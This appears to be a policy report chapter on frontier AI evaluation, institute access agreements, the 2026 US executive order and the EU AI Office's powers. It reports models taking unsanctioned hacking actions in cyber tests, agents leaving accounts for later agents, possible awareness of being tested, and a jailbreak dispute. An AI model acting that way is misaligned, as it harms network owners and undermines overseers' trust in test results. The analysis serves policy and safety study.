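The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The true failure rate may be far below 1%, or even zero. But the testers can say with 95% confidence only that it is no higher than about 1%, which allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

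Even the 1% upper limit depends on two assumptions that real tests often break. One is that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are ten questions, each reworded 30 times, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the testers have only ten independent trials and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

The other assumption is that the trials resemble actual use. The failure rate could be lower in ordinary use than in a test, because an ordinary customer may never send anything like the request that causes a failure. An attacker, however, will look for a request that works and use it repeatedly.

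The July incident shows how hard it is to infer from test results how often a model will misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This does not mean that the model attacks strangers a fifth of the time, because the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it open access to the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The institute's staff wrote that they could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

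Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own records. Its staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. They had overlooked a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Dividing four by 481 million gives a failure rate of about one in 120 million, which is too low. A model without an internet connection cannot break into anything on the internet, and the first stage of the wider search found possible signs of a connection in only 9.2 million transcripts. The right denominator is smaller still, and perhaps nobody knows it.

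A model's awareness of being tested is a harder problem because a larger sample does not solve it. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested in follow-up work on the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, but the models may also have recognised that they were being tested. If they did, three million clean trials would be good evidence only of how they behave in tests.

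### Capability, risk and acceptability

Return to the criminals and the company network. A minister considering the model's release might hear three statements about it:

- The model can break into a network of this kind.
- Releasing it would cause £6 million of extra damage a year.
- That is an acceptable price for the benefits.

People often slide from one of these to the next, but they need different evidence.

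Successful runs on a good cyber range support the statement about capability. The evidence is strongest when other testers can repeat the result and the transcripts show that the agent did not cheat. The statement covers only a simulated network under test conditions, and a real network might have staff watching for intruders.

For the statement about risk, somebody has to estimate what people would do with the model and what would follow. A simple version of the calculation is:

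extra damage = attempts × increase in the chance of success × damage from each success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 gangs a year try to break into such networks, that 2% of them succeed without the model and 5% succeed with it, and that each success costs the victim £1 million. The extra damage is 200 × 0.03 × £1 million, or £6 million a year. A study that compares people with and without the model can help estimate the increase of three percentage points. The number of gangs has to come from the police and intelligence agencies, and the cost of a break-in from victims and insurers. If there were 2,000 gangs, the extra damage would be £60 million a year, even if the model and its score stayed the same.

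A fuller estimate would account for safeguards, for criminals who switch to an open-weight model, and for companies that use the same AI to repair their networks. It would also have to cover new kinds of attack, since the model might attract people who would otherwise never have tried one. In its press release, the UK government described the Trends Report as neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk.

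The calculation is much harder for a harm with no record of past cases, such as people losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests.

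Even if the £6 million estimate is perfect, somebody still has to decide whether that sum is acceptable. This requires a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a model may not be released or must have further safeguards. A software company that expects to save £500 million with the model may think £6 million trivial, while the owner of a small firm that goes bankrupt after a break-in may not. They can agree on every number and still disagree about the release because they differ over how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss and who should bear the cost.

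Other fields have made such choices openly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has long treated a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as about the highest risk that an industrial hazard should impose on the public. Engineers can estimate whether a chemical plant meets those limits, but measuring the plant could not have determined what the limits should be. The UK institute leaves such decisions to others, and the government did not intend the Trends Report to make policy recommendations.

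#### A comparison from outside government

AI companies do make claims about risk, and METR has reviewed some of them. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, includes a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known problems was low, and that monitoring would probably prevent the worst outcomes. It listed the models' awareness of testing among the weaknesses of the argument. Its overall rating was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

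Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of that argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited abilities is also short-lived, because each new model may be more capable.

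The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The UK institute, by contrast, runs its own tests on the models but has not published a comparable verdict on a company's whole argument about risk.

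In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to the company's private data. The review covered the danger that AI systems could automate research and development, including AI research, faster than people could manage the results. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

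A company can set an early-warning threshold well below the point of serious danger, so a model can cross it without posing serious danger. Anthropic set the threshold for automated AI research itself, and had revised it since its previous report. METR's reviewers could examine the evidence and argue that the models had crossed the threshold, but they had no authority to change it or to stop a release if Anthropic disagreed with them.

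## How institutes get access to models without legal power

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic agreed to show it. Most government institutes are in the same position. A developer keeps a new model on computers it controls until release, so testers who want earlier access need its permission. The two sides usually set out their terms in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which records what each intends to do but normally gives neither a right to sue.

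### What the agreements contain

Governments and companies have disclosed little of the exact wording of their access agreements. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives a good idea of what the parties can negotiate: which materials a developer hands over, how its trade secrets and model weights are protected, how much time officials have before release, and who else may see the model.

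What a developer provides largely determines what testers can find. With ordinary access, they can only send prompts, as a customer would. If the developer also supplies a version without safety filters, testers can tell whether an attack failed because the model lacked the capability or because a filter blocked it.

The timing of access matters almost as much. An agreement may cover the weeks before release, the period afterwards, or both. Elicitation alone can take two weeks, so a team that receives a model five days before launch will have to skip much of the work that makes a result reliable.

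The company wants to keep its methods from competitors, and the institute wants to keep its most dangerous test questions from everyone else, including the company's training staff. Testers normally report weaknesses to the developer first. Publication is probably the most sensitive term of an access agreement. A developer may ask to check a report for trade secrets, or it may want a veto, as Anthropic had over METR's review.

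In return for access, a company gets skilled testers at public expense, some of whom know things about weapons or hostile states that the company could not learn elsewhere. It can also tell customers that outsiders have examined its model. The institute can examine the model while there is still time to change it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

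### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

NIST announced the first two American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. The agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published their findings on each within about a month of its release.

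In May 2026 the Commerce Department added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the new agreements allow the US centre to evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan.

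Officials were able to bring in three more companies without a vote in Congress, but the same flexibility let a new administration rewrite the existing terms. The public still does not know exactly what changed. The agreements cover only companies that are willing to sign, and Meta, which makes open-weight models, was not among the five companies.

The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring government clearance of new models. The companies had presumably negotiated their agreements before then, but they had reason to think that testing might become compulsory if they didn't volunteer.

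### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump chose a voluntary scheme. His administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy over worries that it would weaken America's technological lead, then signed the order less than two weeks later. The official text, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), is three pages long, with most of the substance in four sections.

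The White House states the purpose of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in Section 1. It says America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns.

Section 2 covers cyber defence. Federal agencies had 30 or 60 days to begin strengthening their own systems and to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get better defensive tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

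Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of models' hacking ability and choose the score at which a model warrants special attention as a "covered frontier model". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* lists the officials responsible as the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. They must consult the director of NIST, the US centre's parent body, on the tests. But the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and NIST is not on the list of bodies to consult about that decision.

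Giving this job to an intelligence agency has advantages, since the NSA knows a great deal about breaking into networks. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. Outsiders also cannot comment on secret criteria as they can on NIST's draft guidance. The tests cover only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing a virus would not qualify.

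**Section 3(b)** sets out the voluntary framework, which the same officials had to design. A developer could do three things under it:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure

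Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often describe the period, slightly inaccurately, as 30 days before public release.

Section 3(c) bars officials from using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded that participating developers would keep control of their release dates. However, the clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Later in June, the administration used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

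**Section 4** tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It adds no new crimes.

#### How voluntary the scheme was

The order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that such a company might compete less well for government contracts or miss out on federal cybersecurity resources. Ropes & Gray thought the scheme could become a standard that everyone expects companies to meet.

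Within weeks, participation looked less than voluntary. In June, OpenAI's executives told reporters that the promised framework did not yet exist, though the company was already holding back a model at the government's request, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

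In July, sources told CNBC that the government was now deciding which organisations could get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

### Why the review leaves out open-weight models

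The 60 days ran out on 1 August without a public announcement. Three days later, White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle the review process. The officials planned to review only "closed" models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, according to anonymous accounts of the private meeting in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that, as of 5 August, it was unclear whether or when the White House would publish the details.

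The likely reason for the exemption was competition with China, whose companies make many of the leading open-weight models. A review that delayed Meta and Nvidia would not delay DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have little reason to send unreleased models to the NSA. Officials can also download an open-weight model on the day it comes out and test it without permission, as the US centre has done with several Chinese models.

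Once an open-weight model is released, though, it is too late to do much about any dangerous flaw that testers find, because the developer cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can still change it on its own servers. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which the White House decided to leave out. The omission is less serious for now because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but that lag has been shrinking.

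TechCentral.ie also reported a different objection from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. He wrote that the United States still lacked a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models, and that a voluntary scheme for closed models left a few companies with all the uncertainty about what the government would ask for next and what would happen if they refused.

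### The interruption of British access

When the American order appeared in June, Levi and colleagues thought Britain's arrangement gave its government a more established role in testing, though it too was voluntary. By September it was clear that this role depended on the US government as well as the companies.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that only approved partners could use the model and that it had looser safeguards than a public model. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had no chance to test before release. Anthropic said the model was available only to a group of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen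 access in the US and abroad.

Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, noted that the UK institute did test OpenAI's Astra model, which was released the same week. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so the difference is hard to explain by the danger of the models alone.

Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan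 (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in government systems too. The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra unless American agencies had already finished with that model.

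The request seems to have had no legal force. Politico reported that Anthropic, which declined to comment, appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Some later accounts call the request an order, and it may have felt like one to a company that had been subject to export controls three months earlier.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change, which covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI.

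Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Narayan was still "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

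Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, since Mythos 5.1 came out 40 days before the Telegraph's report and the company must have decided to withhold it even earlier. The UK institute could test a model after regaining access, but by then it was too late to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

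### Whether consent works better than compulsion

Defenders of voluntary agreements argue that companies cooperate more under them than they would under a legal duty. They say a company will send engineers to explain its system if it volunteers for testing, but may send lawyers if testing is compulsory. Few governments have tried compulsory testing of unreleased models, so nobody can compare the two approaches directly, but voluntary testing now has a three-year record.

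#### Speed and candour

Voluntary agreements are quicker to set up than legislation. The US government signed agreements with five leading developers in less than two years without passing a law. The UK institute has tested dozens of models, although the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 are not yet in place.

Companies can also act quickly on what testers tell them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A regulator might have got the same result, but probably only after a formal notice, a deadline and perhaps an appeal.

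Developers' candour is harder to measure. OpenAI has given the UK institute versions of its models with the safeguards removed, along with details of how its internal monitoring works. Anthropic was also open about its model's part in the July incident. A statute could require a developer to provide a model and a list of documents, but lawmakers would struggle to specify all the informal help that makes a test work, such as an engineer telling the testers they have used the wrong settings.

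Aviation has a much longer record of this kind of openness. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in more than a million reports, many of them about errors that nobody else would have noticed. An institute that is not a regulator may benefit from similar trust. But American aviation combines voluntary reports with legal powers, since pilots need licences to fly and investigators can demand records after a crash.

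#### Refusal and delay

The handling of Mythos 5.1 is an argument against relying on developers' consent. Anthropic had probably cooperated with the UK institute as fully as any developer, and the two had built up trust over three years. Yet once the US government objected, Anthropic withheld the model from the institute without breaking any law. If a company with a strong public commitment to safety can do that, an institute can expect less cooperation from one that dislikes being tested.

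A company can also cooperate too late to be of much use. By the time Politico reported the White House's request, Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on sale. If the UK institute had to wait for an American review that ended at or after launch, it could still find flaws for the developer to fix, but it could no longer influence whether the developer released the model or in what form.

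#### Dependence on Washington

Britain's dependence on a foreign government is a separate problem, which giving the institute legal powers would only partly solve. Suppose Parliament required every developer to submit its models to the institute before selling them in Britain. That might have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had been free to choose. But if the US government ordered the company to withhold a model that British law required it to submit, the company would probably obey the US government and sell the model in Britain later, or not at all. Under such a law, the company would at least lose British sales by refusing, whereas in September it lost almost nothing.

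Narayan's lobbying worked, but it may not work every time. The UK institute's record of finding flaws gives American companies and their government a reason to restore access. Countries with smaller institutes have even less to bargain with, and an institute with a tenth of the staff might have waited much longer than 17 days.

#### Publishing criticism

Testers who need a company's goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass it. That might explain why the UK institute's Trends Report did not name the developers with the weakest safeguards, so customers could not tell whose products to avoid. But the institute may have withheld the names to avoid telling criminals which models to attack, and it did name Anthropic and OpenAI in its report on the July incident.

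In the clearest known case of suppression, a government order stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Pressure from companies would be much harder to detect, because a tester who softens a sentence to keep next year's access leaves no record of it. Institutes and companies can partly address this by settling the right to publish when they sign the agreement, before either side knows what the tests will find.

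## What makes a body a regulator, and whether an institute should become one

A regulator does not have to bargain for access, because the law gives it power over the companies it supervises. Suppose officials fear that a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. A regulator with a full set of powers could do five things:

- require the developer to hand over the results of its own biology tests
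- inspect the model, whether or not the developer agrees
- set binding rules, for example that every developer must screen requests about dangerous viruses
- stop the release, or take the model off the market
- penalise a developer that disobeys

The power to penalise makes a regulator's other powers enforceable. Without it, a developer can choose whether to comply with a demand for documents.

Few regulators hold all five powers in full. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency can refuse to approve a car, but it does not write the law on what makes a car safe. Asking which powers a body has is therefore more useful than asking whether it counts as a regulator.

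| Power | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require information | No | No | Yes (Article 91 of the AI Act) |
| Inspect | Only with the developer's consent, or once the weights are public | Same as the UK institute | Yes, including source code (Article 92) |
| Set binding rules | No, it publishes research and advice | No, its guidance is voluntary | In part, by filling in details of the Act |
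| Stop a release | No | No, though another part of its department did so in June 2026 | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn (Article 93), but developers need no advance approval |
| Penalise | No | No | Yes (Article 101) |

Most of the powers in the last column formally belong to the European Commission, and the AI Office exercises them as part of it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments made the main rules when they passed the Act. The Commission can adjust some of them, such as the amount of computing that brings a model under the strictest duties, unless Parliament or the governments object within three months.

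### The EU AI Office as tester and enforcer

Like the British and American bodies, the AI Office evaluates models, but it also enforces the law governing those models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

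The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says in its guide to the Act's enforcement that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore hear about many models before their release.

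Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can then demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk, the European Commission can require safeguards under *Article 93*. Under the same article, it can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

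The UK institute's staff could run the same test and find the same danger, but they would then have to persuade the developer to act.

Although the Act calls each of these demands a "request", *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

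These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

#### The changes of July 2026

An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days before the enforcement powers. It left the four articles on models unchanged. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many AI *systems*, the products that companies build on models. Its responsibility covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which seem to include ChatGPT, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include some systems for critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

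For these products, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. They can impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs them, and must publish their decisions with the company's name. The articles on models give them no right to enter premises. Officials could apparently search an office over a chatbot's failure to follow the rules for AI systems, but would have to rely on formal requests to investigate the danger of the model behind it.

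The same law postponed most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, the new powers will mainly serve to enforce transparency rules and bans on certain practices.

#### How the Office intends to use its powers

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and says it may use formal powers if they are not enough. The UK institute deals with companies in a similar way, but in the EU both sides know that enforcement could follow. Christoph thinks the dialogues could work well if they produce commitments that the Commission makes legally binding. If they end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Commission's AI Office is unwilling to confront them.

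Staffing may be a bigger constraint than the law. Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cited the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July law entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

The Office's legal reach is also limited because the Act's duties apply only to developers that put a model on the EU market, directly or inside a product. If a company keeps a dangerous model out of Europe, the Commission probably cannot demand to test it, even though someone could use that model to attack European networks from elsewhere.

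### An order and a request in June 2026

The AI Office is fairly easy to classify because a statute lists its powers. The American government's actions in June 2026 are harder, since no statute on frontier models existed.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it was recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

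Officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable, but Anthropic disagreed with them about how serious it was. Rozenshtein (2026) set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The institute's work thus helped Anthropic argue its case but did not affect who had the power to decide it.

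#### The legal authority for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic, however, applied to foreigners everywhere.

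Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

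Both laws exist, but it is doubtful that they extend this far. American export rules define "technology" roughly as the information needed to develop, make or use some other item. The letter did not name that item. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the answer goes to Canada but the model stays on a server. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

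The government could reply that access eventually gives the technology away. A competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under existing rules, a company can give a foreigner in the United States a finished program without a licence, even though an engineer might, with much effort, work out the source code from it. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework plausible but objected to the lack of standards.

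A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models after reviewing the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

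#### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked the company to limit the release. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

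OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release within weeks. It also said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. An anonymous source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. The government had published no threshold against which the company or the public could check that judgement.

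#### Which of the two was regulation

The order to Anthropic was regulation because a department with legal power over exports stopped the supply of a product. Breaking export controls can bring large fines and up to 20 years in prison. The legal argument for the order is weak, but a regulator that exceeds its authority is still regulating, and the remedy is to challenge it in court.

The request to OpenAI was not regulation in the strict sense, because neither White House office had a statutory power to license models and OpenAI could lawfully have refused. But the company had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, explicitly linked cooperation to that kind of power at a congressional hearing in July. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary scheme in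 the June executive order, he replied that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

The legal difference still mattered to the companies' customers. The Canadian workers' employer had an order to challenge, whereas a firm left off OpenAI's list of partners had only a company's decision not to sell to it. Informal pressure can restrict a model as effectively as an order, but it is much harder to challenge in court.

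Kessler also testified that the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from a company. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the US centre's job. If so, an institute with no regulatory powers provided the technical case for one of the most drastic regulatory acts in the industry's history. The public has not seen the analysis, and accounts differ on how much it influenced the decision.

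The Americans had a powerful means of stopping a release but few milder ones. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the lack of proportionate remedies. European officials can ask for documents, then test, then require a repair. The American approach was much faster, though, which could matter more than good procedure in an emergency. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

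Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, made a similar complaint to Gold about the Fable order, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. He thought the government should be able to recall dangerous models, but described its approach as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Kessler told the July hearing that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models, and cited the June executive order as the framework for now.

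### Whether testers should also regulate

In Britain the debate is about whether the institute should have any of the five powers. The word "statutory" confuses this debate because Parliament could protect the institute's existence and independence in law without giving it power over companies. People who agree that the institute should be statutory may therefore disagree about whether it should have such power.

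The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, recommends an independent statutory body that is not a regulator. Its main premise is that companies work with the institute because they trust it as a technical body, and would be more guarded with one that could punish them. Its models include the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, which advises regulators without being one. The contributors also supported binding duties for the largest developers and thought that a new regulator might eventually be necessary.

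Bank supervision gives good reason to doubt that developers would share less with an institute that could punish them. Supervisors routinely see a bank's most sensitive information even though they can fine the bank or close it, partly because the law requires them to keep that information confidential. Trust did not guarantee access in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. The claim is more convincing for the informal help that a developer's engineers give to testers. The EU's AI Office should eventually provide some evidence, but it has had the power to impose fines for only four months.

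*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would turn the institute into a licensing authority. Developers would need one licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations and another to build products on it. Data centres above a certain size would also need a licence. A board could order a company to shut a model down, and the law would prohibit some kinds of AI, including systems more intelligent than people at general tasks.

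The argument for making an institute a regulator starts from the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If that risk is serious, it is reckless to rely on promises that companies can break, and the institute already employs people who understand the models. But to license a model, those people would have to judge that it is safe enough, and their tests give only a lower bound on what it can do. ControlAI would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to make a robust case for safety. That is a reasonable answer, but if nobody yet knows how to make such a case, the regulator would have to refuse every advanced model or accept weak evidence.

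Some details would also cover more people than the argument requires. The threshold for data centres is 10^17 operations per second, about the capacity of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. A centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule would therefore cover many university and business computers that could not realistically train a frontier model. A ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems might, if taken literally, stop a developer from using a coding assistant.

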